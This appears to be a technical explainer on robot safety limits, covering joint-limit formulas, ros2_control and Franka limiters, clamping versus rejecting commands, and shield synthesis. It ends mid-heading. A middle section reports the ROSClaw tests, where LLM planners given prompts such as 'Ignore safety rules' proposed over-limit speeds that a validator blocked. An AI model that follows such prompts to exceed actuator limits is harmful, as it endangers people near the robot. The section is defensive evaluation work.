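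The PR2, a two-armed research robot from the company Willow Garage, used a pair of linked bounds. Its controllers commanded effort, so a position limit had to act through velocity. *Joint Safety Limits Explained* gives the formulas for the upper end of the range:

- highest velocity = −k_position × (position − upper soft limit)
- highest effort = −k_velocity × (velocity − highest velocity)

The soft limit lies a set distance inside the hardware limit. When the joint is far from the soft limit, the first formula gives a large number, so the ordinary velocity limit applies instead. As the joint approaches the soft limit, the highest permitted velocity shrinks to zero, and beyond it the value becomes negative, so the joint has to move back. The second formula converts this velocity bound into a limit on torque, or effort. If the joint is moving slower than the bound, the motor may still push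 it forwards, but if it is moving faster, the highest permitted effort is negative and the motor must brake. Effort is also capped at a fixed value, 30 N·m in the document's example.

The gain k_position has to suit the joint's maximum deceleration. Under this rule, speed is proportional to the distance left, so the required deceleration is k_position × speed. For the joint in the worked example, a gain of 10 per second would require 10 rad/s² at top speed, five times the joint's limit. A gain of 2 stays within the limit but starts slowing the joint 0.5 rad before the end of its range, compared with 0.25 rad for the square-root bound. The joint also arrives slowly under the PR2's rule, since with a gain of 2 the remaining distance halves about every 0.35 seconds.

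The Franka Research 3 uses the square root. In its published limits, Franka Robotics gives this formula for each joint's highest velocity towards its upper limit:

highest velocity = min( maximum velocity, max( 0, −offset + √(2 × deceleration × (upper limit − position)) ) )

The lower limit uses a mirror image of this formula. The formula differs from the textbook bound only by the offset, which lowers the curve so that the permitted speed reaches zero slightly before the limit.

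Franka Robotics' *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h* (2023) gives joint 1 a maximum velocity of 2.62 rad/s, an offset of 0.30 rad/s and an upper limit of 2.7501 rad. The formula takes the square root of 12.0 times the distance left to the limit, then subtracts the offset. The factor of 12.0 corresponds to a deceleration of 6 rad/s². With 0.1 rad left, the joint may move at √1.2 − 0.30, or about 0.80 rad/s. The formula begins to slow the joint about 0.71 rad from the limit and reduces the permitted speed to zero at 0.0075 rad from it.

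The braking curve uses only 60% of the joint's 10 rad/s² acceleration limit, which leaves room for the once-per-cycle error in the worked example and for some delay.

Franka Robotics also supplies a rate limiter in this library for programs that send commands to the arm. It takes the new command and the last commanded position, velocity and acceleration, then caps velocity, acceleration and jerk over a 1-millisecond cycle. With a jerk limit of 5,000 rad/s³, acceleration can change by at most 5 rad/s² per cycle, so a joint needs two cycles to reach its maximum of 10 rad/s². At that acceleration, velocity changes by 0.01 rad/s per cycle. Torque commands can change by at most 1,000 N·m per second, or 1 N·m per cycle.

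Each cap is 0.001 below the arm's own value, presumably so that a corrected command doesn't cross the threshold at which the arm aborts the motion. The file also has a term that would lower the velocity caps further to allow for lost network packets, but it sets the number of lost packets to zero, so a program on an unreliable network gets no extra margin.

Franka Robotics has since deprecated the functions with these fixed numbers. On system version 5.9.0 and later, programs should read the velocity limits from the robot instead. This is better because limits copied into a client program can go out of date when the manufacturer changes the firmware.

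### Measured or commanded position

The algorithm above starts each step from the last position the layer sent rather than from the joint's measured position. In practice, a limiter that relies on measurements alone can severely impair the robot, although it seems safer because measurements reflect what the arm is doing.

ROS's *Changelog for package joint_limits_interface* describes a wheeled robot whose wheels each had an acceleration limit of 15 rad/s². With measured velocity as the reference, the robot could not even reach 2 rad/s². The developers called the feedback far too slow for this use and switched to the previous command as the reference.

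A delay is enough to explain the effect. Suppose the measured velocity lags the command by eight cycles. Each new command can exceed the measurement by at most one cycle's worth of acceleration, but the measurement is the velocity commanded eight cycles earlier. The command therefore rises by that amount only once every eight cycles, and the robot accelerates at 15 / 8, or just under 2 rad/s².

Developers have met this problem more than once. The same changelog lists a similar change for position-controlled joints in 2013, to help simple robots with poor tracking or slow updates. In the newer framework, ROS's *Changelog for package joint_limits* records a change in January 2025 to use the actual position as the reference, and another in April 2025 to use the previous command for position interfaces.

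Clamping each setpoint relative to the previous command can let the setpoints move ahead of a blocked joint. If an obstacle holds the joint still for 0.3 seconds while the setpoints advance at 1 rad/s, the gap between command and joint grows to 0.3 rad. Every setpoint satisfies every limit, but a drive with a position gain of 20 per second then commands 6 rad/s as soon as the obstacle gives way.

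A good limiter measures each step from the previous command, so that delay doesn't slow the robot, and separately caps the gap between the command and the measured position. The functions in ros2_control's *joint_limits_helpers.hpp* (2024) accept the measured position and velocity as well as the previous command, so the framework has the data for such a check.

The stored command also has to start from the joint's current state. An arm may sag or someone may move it by hand during a stop, and a limiter that kept its old command would make the arm jump when it restarts. In ros2_control's *joint_saturation_limiter.hpp* (2024), the limiter copies the joint's current state when it is configured and clears the stored command on a reset. The older ROS code has a reset for mode switches and emergency stops.

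### Several joints together

A robot's hand moves in a straight line only if its joints keep the right proportions. Clamping each joint separately changes those proportions.

Suppose a machine has two sliding axes at right angles, each limited to 1 metre per second, and the planner commands 2.0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Clamping each axis separately gives 1.0 and 0.5, so the tool travels at 27 degrees to the first axis instead of the planned 14. After moving half a metre along the first axis, it is 12.5 centimetres farther along the second axis than planned. If the planner checked its planned path for collisions, that check doesn't cover the path the tool actually takes.

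Scaling avoids the bend by slowing every axis in the same proportion, so the tool keeps its direction but takes longer to arrive. The layer divides each axis's limit by its requested speed, then multiplies every requested speed by the smallest ratio. Here the ratio is 0.5, so speeds of 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25. On a jointed arm, the hand's path curves within each step, but over a few milliseconds the deviation from a straight line is tiny.

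The *enforce_limits.hpp File Reference* for MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning package for ROS 2, describes a function that reduces the position change and velocity of a group of joints to satisfy their velocity limits. The older ROS limiter clamps each joint separately.

Scaling can stop the whole arm when one joint reaches the end of its range. If the planner keeps commanding that joint outwards, its permitted speed is zero, so the common factor is zero too, and the other joints stop even if they were moving the hand away from danger. Scaling can also be impossible because a factor such as 0.5 may require a fast joint to slow down more sharply than its acceleration limit allows.

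A reasonable compromise is to scale all joints together to meet velocity limits, which a fast planner may hit often, and then apply each joint's braking and acceleration bounds separately. The second step can still bend the path, so a layer that protects a crowded workspace should stop the robot if that step makes a large correction.

### Effects on the control loops above and below

A clamp can disrupt an upstream controller that keeps a running sum of past errors, as a drive's velocity loop does. If the clamp holds the joint short of its target, the error remains however large the controller's command, and the sum keeps growing, which engineers call wind-up.

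An error of 0.5 rad that lasts for 2 seconds adds 1 rad·s to the sum. When the planner commands the joint to move back, an equal error in the other direction takes another 2 seconds to cancel that amount. For part of that time, the controller may still be commanding motion towards the limit. The clamp keeps the joint inside its range, but the robot doesn't respond to the new target, which could matter if it was meant to retreat from a person.

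ROS's *joint_limits_interface Documentation* explains that the limiter runs after the controllers have updated and overwrites their commands without keeping a copy of the originals. A controller therefore can't detect the correction unless it compares its output with the value the limiter passed.

Windup has two common remedies. The controller can stop adding to its error sum while its output is at a limit, or it can subtract from that sum a share of the difference between the requested output and the limited output. ros2_control added new anti-windup strategies for its standard feedback controller and its trajectory controller in the Kilted Kaiju release. These strategies only work if the controller is configured with the limit, so its own output limits should match the enforcement layer's or be slightly tighter.

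An effort cap that is too low can let an arm fall, because the arm needs torque just to stay where it is. A 2-kilogram load held half a metre out from a joint exerts a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 9.8 N·m on it. If someone caps the effort at 8 N·m to make contact gentler, the motor can't hold the load, even though the limiter is working as configured. If we ignore the arm's own weight, the load starts to fall at about 3.6 rad/s² and drops roughly 0.4 rad in the first half-second.

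An effort cap should apply only to the torque beyond what gravity requires. The layer computes the holding torque from a model of the arm, subtracts it from the command, clamps the remainder and adds the holding torque back. This only works if the model includes any object in the gripper.

The PR2's soft limits can also make an arm sag. At rest, the highest permitted effort is k_velocity × k_position × the distance to the soft limit. This is zero at the limit itself, so an arm that needs upward torque there will sink until the formula permits enough to hold it. With gains of 2 and 100, the arm must be 0.049 rad, or nearly 3 degrees, from the soft limit to hold 9.8 N·m. The simpler effort limiter in the older ROS code cuts off outward effort abruptly once a joint passes its limit, so an arm raised slightly too far loses its support and drops back into range.

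### The ros2_control limiter

ros2_control has had working limits for a shorter time than its users might assume. In July 2022, AndyZe (2022) answered a confused user on the ROS question site that the framework's trajectory controller didn't enforce joint limits at all. MoveIt was the part of the system that obeyed them. A learned policy that streamed setpoints to the robot without going through MoveIt would have had no such protection. According to the ROS changelog, developers added a clamping limiter in July 2024 and integrated limit enforcement into the framework in April 2025.

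ROS's *Template Class JointSaturationLimiter* describes a limiter that first uses the position limits to adjust the desired velocity, then applies the velocity limit and finally the acceleration limit. If the measured position is already out of bounds when a position command arrives, the limiter raises an error instead of clamping. The helper code defines a tolerance of 0.0087 rad, or half a degree, for this error.

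An engineer can switch limits on or off for the whole robot, for one joint or for one type of command on a joint. ros2_control's *Controller Manager*, the manual page for the framework's main component, lists the global switch as off by default in the Jazzy release, but the example settings for the development version have it on. Moving a configuration file that relies on the default from a newer system to Jazzy could therefore disable every limit.

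The controller manager prints the limits in force at start-up, and they are worth checking because a missing limit can change the command a joint receives. In the ros2_control example, a joint has position, velocity and effort limits but none for acceleration, deceleration or jerk. With that configuration, the joint in the worked example would probably receive 0.91 rad instead of 0.905.

The limiter also logs its corrections, which can become a nuisance. In *Parameter to disable specific joint-limited interfaces*, cooperrunyan describes a slow sliding joint with a limit of 0.1 metres per second and a 50 Hz control loop. Any command more than 2 millimetres from the last one exceeds the velocity limit. The planner sent targets much farther away than that and left the actuator to catch up, so warnings flooded the log. Setting a very high velocity limit would stop the warnings, but the simulated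 joint would then move faster than the real one.

Industrial equipment may clamp a command without reporting it. Beckhoff's *Limitation of the output value* describes a command that sends a value to a drive. If the value is out of range, the controller limits it automatically and gives no error message. If nobody has configured limits, it applies none. Leaving out the message keeps the log readable but hides a faulty planner. Counting corrections and raising one alarm when the rate climbs would keep the log readable and help expose the fault.

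The limiter has had bugs. The ROS changelog lists a July 2025 fix for limiters that crashed when a joint had several types of command. Such a crash can also stop the controllers, which run in the same process as the limiter. The changelog also lists a February 2026 fix for the option that disables limits.

### Simpler caps: LeRobot and LabGuard

LeRobot is an open-source library for training and running robot policies. Its main safeguard is a setting called max_relative_target. The code change that introduced it, *Add safety limits on relative action target*, makes the program read each motor's present position, subtract it from the policy's target and cap the difference. According to comments in LeRobot's configuration file, the default for Aloha, a two-armed robot, is 5 degrees per request.

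The cap limits movement per request, so the speed it permits depends on how often requests arrive. A 5-degree cap allows at most about 100 degrees per second at 20 requests a second, and about 250 degrees per second at 50 requests a second. A developer who speeds up the control loop therefore raises the permitted speed, even if the cap stays the same.

On such arms, measuring from the present position keeps a blocked joint's target within 5 degrees of the joint, which limits how hard a simple position servo can push. It also makes motion less smooth. *Teleoperation*, a guide from the arm manufacturer Trossen Robotics, warns of this effect and recommends a value of 5 for the first run. According to LeRobot's comments, users can raise the cap or remove it once they feel more confident. The cap is therefore a precaution for early tests, and anyone who relies on it later has to check that it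 is still in place.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates written laboratory rules into checks on a simulated robot. The system's motion filter caps each joint at 80% of its maximum velocity and keeps the hand inside a fixed box. It also steers targets away from a joint's limits, with a fixed safety margin at each end. The margins resemble those of control barrier functions, which limit commands according to the robot's state, but the researchers don't claim that method's guarantees.

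A fixed margin must be large enough for the joint to stop from its highest speed. In the worked example, a joint capped at 0.8 rad/s needs 0.16 rad to stop. With a smaller margin, the joint overruns the limit at full speed. A margin of 0.16 rad prevents this but removes 0.16 rad from each end of the range, even when the joint is moving slowly. The square-root bound avoids this trade-off with one extra calculation.

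On ordinary simulated tasks, the complete system intervened in no more than 0.5% of control steps. On a pouring task that Yang and colleagues designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the motion filter alone cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run and collisions from 1.9 to 0.7. The success rate rose from 10% to 30%, or from three to nine of 30 runs. The violation count came from the same kind of compiled checks that the system enforces, so the drop in collisions is better evidence that the filter helped.

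## Rejecting a command versus rewriting it

When a planner's command exceeds a limit, clamping it to the nearest permitted command keeps the robot moving. But if the command exceeds the limit because the planner is faulty, the clamped command may be as wrong as the original. An enforcement layer can instead reject the command, switch to a backup controller or stop the robot.

| Response | What the motor does next | What the planner learns | What goes into the log |
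|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and report | Continues with the last accepted command | That the command failed and, ideally, why | The request and the reason for refusing it |
| Reject silently | Continues with the last accepted command | Nothing, unless it measures the robot | Often nothing |
| Clamp | Follows the nearest permitted command | Nothing, unless the layer sets a flag | The altered command; the original only if the layer saves it first |
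| Replace | Follows a trusted backup controller | That it has lost control, if the layer reports the switch | The request, the backup's command and the time of the switch |
| Stop | Brakes, then usually stays still until a reset | That the motion has ended and must restart from rest | A fault code and, on some robots, the last few commands |

When a layer rejects a command, the last accepted command stays in force. In position mode this is usually harmless because the joint holds its last accepted angle, but in velocity mode the robot keeps moving. If a wheeled robot is driving at 0.5 metres per second and the layer rejects a request for 5, the robot continues at 0.5. It also keeps moving if the layer rejects a badly formatted stop command. A layer that rejects velocity commands therefore needs a timeout behind it, or has to send a zero-velocity command itself.

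*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives a condition that each kind of safeguard must meet. A validator, which rejects commands, must never approve one that breaks the rule. A filter, which rewrites commands, blocks only the violations that its model of the robot can predict. A monitor that hands over to a fallback must switch early enough for the fallback to work.

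For whole tasks, a layer can also ask a person. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the hazards in a spoken-style instruction, and fixed rules then authorise it, reject it or defer it until someone supplies the missing information. On the team's own benchmark of 230 tasks, the system authorised 92.8% of the safe instructions and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, prompted to make the same three-way choice alone, also authorised no unsafe instructions but only 51.8% of the safe ones. However, the full system asked for help on only 28.3% of the ambiguous instructions. A person takes seconds to answer, so asking suits a request such as "bring the bottle to the bedroom" but not a setpoint.

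### One bad target, several drives

Drive makers handle a target position beyond the end of an axis's range in different ways. Nanotec's firmware limits the target to the permitted range. SEW-Eurodrive's *Behavior of the software limit switches* describes a drive that issues an error message if its target monitoring is on. Schneider Electric's *Software Limit Switches* describes a drive that starts the move anyway, stops the motor at the limit and then enters a quick-stop state, although in some operating modes it checks the target first.

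Swapping one of these drives for another can therefore change the robot's response even if the planner stays the same. The first and last drives both move the axis to the end of its range. With the first, the planner may treat the move as successful, while the last needs a reset afterward.

### Franka's necessary and recommended conditions

Franka Robotics uses both stopping and rewriting on the same arm. It divides its rules for streamed commands into necessary and recommended conditions. If a command breaks a necessary condition, the arm aborts the motion at once. If it breaks only a recommended condition, the arm adjusts the trajectory and doesn't follow the commanded one exactly.

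Joint motion commands must stay within the limits on angle, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and the limits on torque and its rate of change are recommended. Torque commands must stay within the limit on torque's rate of change, and the limit on torque itself is recommended. A commanded hand pose must be mathematically valid, and the hand's motion and the resulting joint angles and velocities must stay in range.

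If a program in torque mode raises the first joint's torque smoothly to 100 N·m, above the limit of 87, the arm keeps moving with a reduced torque. If the program instead jumps from 0 to 5 N·m in one millisecond, the arm aborts because the torque, though small, changes at 5,000 N·m per second, five times the permitted rate. A plausible reason for the difference is that an excessive torque can be replaced with the nearest permitted value, whereas a sudden jump suggests that the program is no longer tracking the arm's state correctly.

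After an abort, the next motion has to start from the arm's current position and from rest, so the planner can't resume its old trajectory. If the first point of a trajectory is too far from where the arm is, the controller raises a "start_pose_invalid" error.

The planner also gets a lot of feedback. According to Franka Robotics' programming guide, each abort raises a named error with a log of recent values. During normal motion, the arm returns the values it received and tracked in the last cycle, so a program can compare them with what it sent. A program can also clear most errors itself, but the guide advises checking the error text first. If a developer skips that check and puts the recovery call in a loop, the arm stops and restarts repeatedly while nobody investigates the cause.

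According to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, the company turned on its rate limiter, which rewrites commands, by default in June 2018 and turned it off by default in September 2022. A program whose slightly rough commands ran on the older library could therefore start to abort after an update. In the current documentation, *Class Robot*, the company warns that the limiter "could distort your motion!"

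The company strongly recommends turning off the limiter and its smoothing filter for the first tests of a new control program, because limiting a rough signal can make the arm unstable. Both are meant to protect against lost network packets when the program already sends smooth commands. This advice is sensible for other robots too, so a team with a new planner would start by rejecting commands that exceed the limits, fix the faults this exposes, and then add rewriting.

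### ROSClaw: allow or block

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) tested rejection with language models as planners. The system connects OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, to ROS 2. The model acts through eight tools, including ones that publish a message, start a navigation goal or fetch a camera image. Before a tool call runs, a validator allows or blocks it and attaches a reason. ROSClaw carries out an allowed call unchanged. If the validator blocks a call, ROSClaw returns the reason to the model so that the model can plan again.

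The main test robot was a small wheeled TurtleBot3, limited to 1.0 m/s and 1.5 rad/s. The model could publish velocities, send navigation goals and read the sensors. ROSClaw blocked everything else, including service calls and parameter writes. This closes some of the ways around a check that were described earlier, at least for commands that go through ROSClaw's tools. An emergency stop worked independently of the model.

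The researchers connected four models to the TurtleBot3, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree G1 humanoid. They wrote ten adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Go as fast as you can", and gave each model every prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on each of the other robots. The percentages below are the shares of prompts that led to at least one blocked command.

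| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Blocked commands per prompt (TurtleBot3) | Median speed requested when over the limit (TurtleBot3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 | 1.22 × limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 × limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 0.78 | 1.44 × limit |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.21 | 1.57 × limit |

The robots executed none of the blocked commands. The design guarantees this at the tool's own interface, because the code that publishes a velocity runs only after the validator has approved it. The experiment also could not detect unsafe commands that the validator allowed, because Cardenas and colleagues counted an attempt only when the validator blocked something.

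The guarantee is also limited to speeds that the model sets directly. When the model sends a navigation goal, ROSClaw checks and logs the request, but the navigation software chooses the speed. A robot can still hit a wall at 0.9 metres per second unless the operator turns on a guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 metres of an obstacle.

The rates at which the models proposed forbidden commands are more informative. On the TurtleBot3, with identical instructions and limits, Llama 4 had commands blocked on nearly five times as many prompts as GPT-5.2. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance. All four models date from early 2026, and Cardenas and colleagues present the numbers to illustrate their method, not as a lasting ranking. Newer models may do much better or fail differently, but a developer who changes the model behind a robot should expect the load on the enforcement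 layer to change too.

### Showing the planner its limits

The researchers also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, an open-source agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for ROS robots. Both frameworks ran GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3 and enforced the same speed limits. The model's instructions included those limits in only half of the conditions.

Showing the limits cut the share of adversarial prompts that led to a block from 22% to 14% with ROSA and from 12% to 9% with ROSClaw. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so ROSClaw's improvement amounts to three prompts and could easily be chance. The two changes also differed, since ROSA's fuller instructions added the list of permitted interfaces as well as the speed limits, whereas the researchers removed only the numbers from ROSClaw's.

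Even so, telling the planner its limits has almost no downside, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose slightly in both frameworks. When both planners could see the limits, ROSClaw still completed 84.0% of these tasks to ROSA's 75.5%. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to error messages that help the model replan after a rejection, though they didn't test the messages separately from the frameworks' other differences.

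Telling the planner its actuator limits does not replace enforcing them. Even when given the limits, GPT-5.2 produced commands that exceeded them on 9% of prompts.

### When the planner sends the same command again

A rejection helps only if the planner changes its plan. Cardenas and colleagues also gave the models 20 ordinary tasks, such as patrolling between three points. In 19% of the failures, the model kept resending a blocked command with the same parameters. These loops made up 4% of Claude's failures and 31% of Llama 4's.

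ROSClaw had no mechanism to break such a loop. A model turn took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average, so ten retries would last 13 to 23 seconds. During that time, the last accepted command determines what the robot does. The researchers plan to limit the number of retries and then trigger a fallback or an emergency stop.

Obi and colleagues' system already has such a limit, and withdraws its approval of a task if the plan still breaks a rule after a set number of repairs. Once the system's monitor has halted a running task, it refuses every later action, so the planner can't get past the halt by sending more explanations or retries.

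Explaining why a plan was rejected can help an AI planner correct it. Samani and Atkeson describe a 2023 study in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks, and 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. After GPT-4 revised the rejected plans using feedback from a conventional rule checker, 88 were valid. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. The feedback therefore has to come from a checker that can tell good plans from bad ones, which is easier to build for a speed limit than for judging whether a task is safe.

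### The case for rejection

Rejection preserves a command's meaning because the robot either does what the planner requested or does nothing new. Clamping would have reduced every over-limit speed in the ROSClaw tests to the limit. In response to "Maximum speed, no limits," the robot would have driven at its configured limit, and the model would have received an apparent success. With rejection, the model receives a reason, and the log records the speed it requested.

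That record matters for judging the planner. Samani and Atkeson advise storing each command before any filter acts on it, because the filtered outcome reflects both the planner and the filter. In the block-stacking study, the 88% success rate measures GPT-4 plus the checker, and a team could not have recovered the 40% figure from the final plans alone. ROSClaw also logs each proposed call before the validator's decision takes effect.

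It also helps to record why a command failed. Julio's forum post *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a similar layer whose logs separate malformed or undeclared actions from well-formed requests that exceed a limit. A rise in malformed actions is probably due to a software change, while more requests over the limit suggest a problem with the planner's decisions.

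False alarms are a drawback of rejection because rejecting a harmless command interrupts the task, whereas a clamp that changes it by a few per cent may go unnoticed. Another developer, whose own safety check fired on about 4% of harmless episodes, replied to the post that the developers of any such layer should publish how often it interrupts harmless work.

### The gap in a fast stream

Rejecting a tool call uses up one model turn, but dropping a single command from a stream of setpoints sent 1 millisecond apart can disable the robot.

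Suppose a joint is moving at 1 rad/s, with setpoints 0.001 rad apart and a velocity limit of 1.5 rad/s. One setpoint arrives corrupted, and the layer drops it. The next setpoint is correct, but it lies 0.002 rad from the last accepted position. That implies 2 rad/s, so the layer rejects it too. The one after that is 0.003 rad away and implies 3 rad/s. The gap keeps growing, so the layer rejects every correct setpoint that follows the corrupted one.

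The layer can avoid this lock-out by accounting for the missed cycle when it computes the velocity, but the servo still pauses for a millisecond and then has to catch up. In a fast stream, rejection therefore works best as the start of a controlled stop, after which the planner starts again from the joint's real position. Franka's arm enforces this sequence when a command violates its necessary conditions.

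Silent rejection is even worse, because another component may substitute its own command. When Franka's controller misses a packet, it extrapolates by assuming constant acceleration or constant torque, and it ends the motion only when packets stay missing for 20 milliseconds. If a layer silently dropped commands to this arm, the arm would follow extrapolated commands that neither the planner nor the layer had chosen.

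### What rewriting hides

Rewriting a command avoids the gap left by rejecting it, because the robot still receives a valid command in every cycle. But the planner may continue as though the robot had carried out the original command.

Suppose a planner sends a wheeled robot forwards at 2 metres per second for one second and then tells it to turn left into a corridor. A clamp at 1 metre per second halves the distance, so the robot turns a metre too early and heads for the wall, even though every command the motors received was within the speed limit. The planner could detect the error if it measured the robot's position, but not if it estimated position by adding up its own commands. A learned policy falls between these cases because it receives new camera images, but its training may not have included altered commands.

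A rewriting layer should therefore report its corrections. Many drives have a standard place to do this. For example, according to Synapticon's *Using Statusword and Controlword*, bit 11 of the drive's status message is 1 when the drive has limited a control value. According to the ROS documentation, the limiter in ros2_control returns "true" whenever it enforces a limit, so the surrounding code can count corrections. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a fuller version, in which each layer sends a structured status report upwards after a violation and the planner can then compute a new plan.

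The upstream controller also has to use the report. Kollmorgen's *Overtravel Conditions* describes an example from industrial machinery. When an axis reaches a limit switch, the drive ignores further motion commands in that direction and sets the same bit 11. While the bit is on, the motion controller keeps its own position value equal to the axis's actual position, so the axis doesn't jump when the drive starts following commands again. On the company's first-generation drives, an engineer has to enable this behaviour with a setting.

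### Three faulty commands

A planner commands the first joint of a Franka arm to move at 2.75 rad/s, 5% over its limit of 2.62 rad/s. If the enforcement layer clamps the speed to the limit, the joint is 0.13 rad, or about 7.5 degrees, behind the plan after one second. If the layer stops the joint instead, braking at 10 rad/s² takes about a quarter of a second and 0.34 rad, and the planner then has to start a new motion. Clamping therefore disturbs the task far less when the excess is small and occasional.

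Unless the user has turned on the rate limiter, Franka's arm aborts in this case, because staying within the velocity limit is a necessary condition. Aborting is reasonable in a laboratory, where a researcher can correct the program. In a factory or a home, a clamp with the correction count and alarm described earlier is usually better. A rising count of small excesses probably means the planner is using the wrong limit.

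A NaN (not a number) command has no nearest permitted value, so it cannot be clamped. Franka's library has raised an error for NaN and infinite commands since January 2018. Franka Robotics' *Function franka::limitRate* describes a function that limits commands that change too fast but rejects those that are NaN or infinite.

In a tool call, a velocity field may contain text instead of a number. Such malformed parameters accounted for 38% of Llama 4's failures in the ROSClaw tests and 8% of Claude's. The layer can return an error stating that the field requires a number, which the model can supply within a couple of seconds, instead of guessing that "fast" means the maximum speed. A fast command stream leaves no time for that exchange, and a NaN often comes from a broken calculation that will produce another one in the next cycle, so the layer should bring the joint to a controlled stop.

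When a command contains a unit error, the effect of clamping it depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a planner wants to lower a gripper by 5 millimetres but sends the number 5 to an interface that reads metres. If the gripper can descend 0.30 metres before it leaves its permitted box, a position clamp reduces the command from 5 metres to 0.30. The gripper then travels 60 times as far as intended, perhaps into the table, while its speed and target position both stay within limits. The service that Talwar and colleagues built clamps target points in the same way.

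The original command was obviously wrong because no tabletop arm can reach 5 metres. Rejecting it would have stopped the motion, and an error message with the unit and the permitted range would have pointed to the cause.

In the opposite case, the planner commands a wheeled robot to advance 1 millimetre instead of the intended 1 metre. The command is within every limit, so the limit check neither clamps nor rejects it. The robot barely moves, but the planner continues as if it had advanced the full metre. Only comparing the expected position with the measured one can catch this error.

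### Matching the response to the fault

The size of a violation helps identify its cause. A request slightly above a limit probably comes from a sound plan that left too little margin, whereas one a thousand times too large probably comes from a unit error. An enforcement layer can therefore use two thresholds for each quantity, the limit itself and an outer threshold beyond it. The layer clamps requests that fall between the two and rejects any beyond the outer threshold. Engineers can set the outer threshold based on the largest excess they see in normal operation.

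Using the size of a violation to decide whether to reject or rewrite a command works for quantities that the planner sends, such as a target position or speed. It works poorly for velocities and accelerations that the enforcement layer computes from successive setpoints, because one lost packet can make an ordinary motion appear to far exceed a limit. For those quantities, the duration of the violation is a better guide.

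| Fault | Response to a tool call | Response in a fast stream |
|---|---|---|
| Value slightly over a limit | Reject and state the limit | Clamp, set a flag and count corrections |
| Value far beyond any plausible request | Reject and state the unit and range | Controlled stop, then report |
| Not a number, or the wrong number of values | Reject and state the expected format | Controlled stop, then report |
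| A single jump between setpoints | Does not arise | Limit the rate and set a flag; stop if the gap persists |
| The same refused command again | Stop after a fixed number of retries and alert a person | Controlled stop |
| A request to an interface that is off limits | Reject and report | Reject and report |
| An ambiguous or hazardous task | Ask a person, or reject | Too late to ask; settle it before motion starts |
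| No fresh command | Hold still, if that is safe | Replace with a backup controller, or stop |
| A value within limits but wrong | Compare the result with the plan | Compare the measured motion with the plan |

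## Shields computed from a written rule

An engineer can work out the formula for the braking bound in the clamping example by hand for one joint. Many useful rules have no such formula. For example, a legged robot may have to slow down on slippery ground or walk steadily for a while after a shove. For such rules, a program can compute the enforcement layer, called a shield, from the written rule and a model of the machine. The shield comes with a proof that its output always satisfies the rule, provided the model is right.

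### Monitors that halt or edit a program

The theory comes from computer security, where researchers asked which rules a monitor can enforce while a program runs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that check each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step is forbidden. A security automaton describes such a monitor as a set of states, each with its own permitted steps. For example, to prevent a program from sending messages after it has read a file, the automaton starts in a state that permits everything and moves to a state that permits everything except sending once the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

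Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, "the joint never turns past 1 rad" is a safety property, but "the arm eventually returns home" isn't, because the arm could still return however long it has been away.

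Halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program, so halting doesn't prevent the violation. The same problem arises with a drive that must receive a fresh setpoint every millisecond, because halting the sender breaks the rule at once. Schneider saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, but on a moving robot, something else must bring the joints to rest.

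*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends the monitor to an edit automaton, which can halt a program, suppress single actions and insert new ones. The automaton's output must obey the rule, and a program that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning.

One of their examples is a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, a monitor that can only halt has no good option, because the passenger may still show one. A monitor that can insert actions immediately adds "show ticket to the driver". If the passenger shows the ticket later, the duplicate does no harm.

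This extra power depends on the monitor having some freedom over the order and number of actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, in which the monitor must release each action of a well-behaved program before considering the next. If the program can issue any sequence of actions, a monitor held to this standard can enforce only safety properties, even with editing. The researchers recommend the standard wherever a delay would change what the program does. Motor commands meet this condition, since a setpoint that arrives 50 milliseconds late produces a different motion.

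A motor controller must output exactly one setpoint per cycle. A monitor that halts the output or suppresses a setpoint leaves a gap, and one that inserts an extra setpoint delays all the later ones. The monitor can therefore only change a setpoint's value, and it must do so immediately, without information about what the planner will send next. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) develops shields for such systems, which computer scientists call reactive. Its examples are digital circuits, which have the same constraint.

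### Finding a shield by solving a game

Bloem and colleagues treat the problem as a two-player game. At each step, the opponent chooses the sensor readings and the planner's command, and then the shield chooses the output. The shield loses if the system ever breaks the rule. Because the opponent may pick any command, a shield that wins this game enforces the rule for any planner, including one an attacker controls.

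A computer can solve the game by working backwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain in a review of the field:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the shield does, the opponent can force the system into a marked state in the next step.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.

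The remaining states form the winning region, from which the shield can keep the rule forever. At run time, the shield changes any command that would take the system out of this region and passes the rest unchanged. All the searching happens before the robot starts, so the shield then needs little more than a table lookup.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

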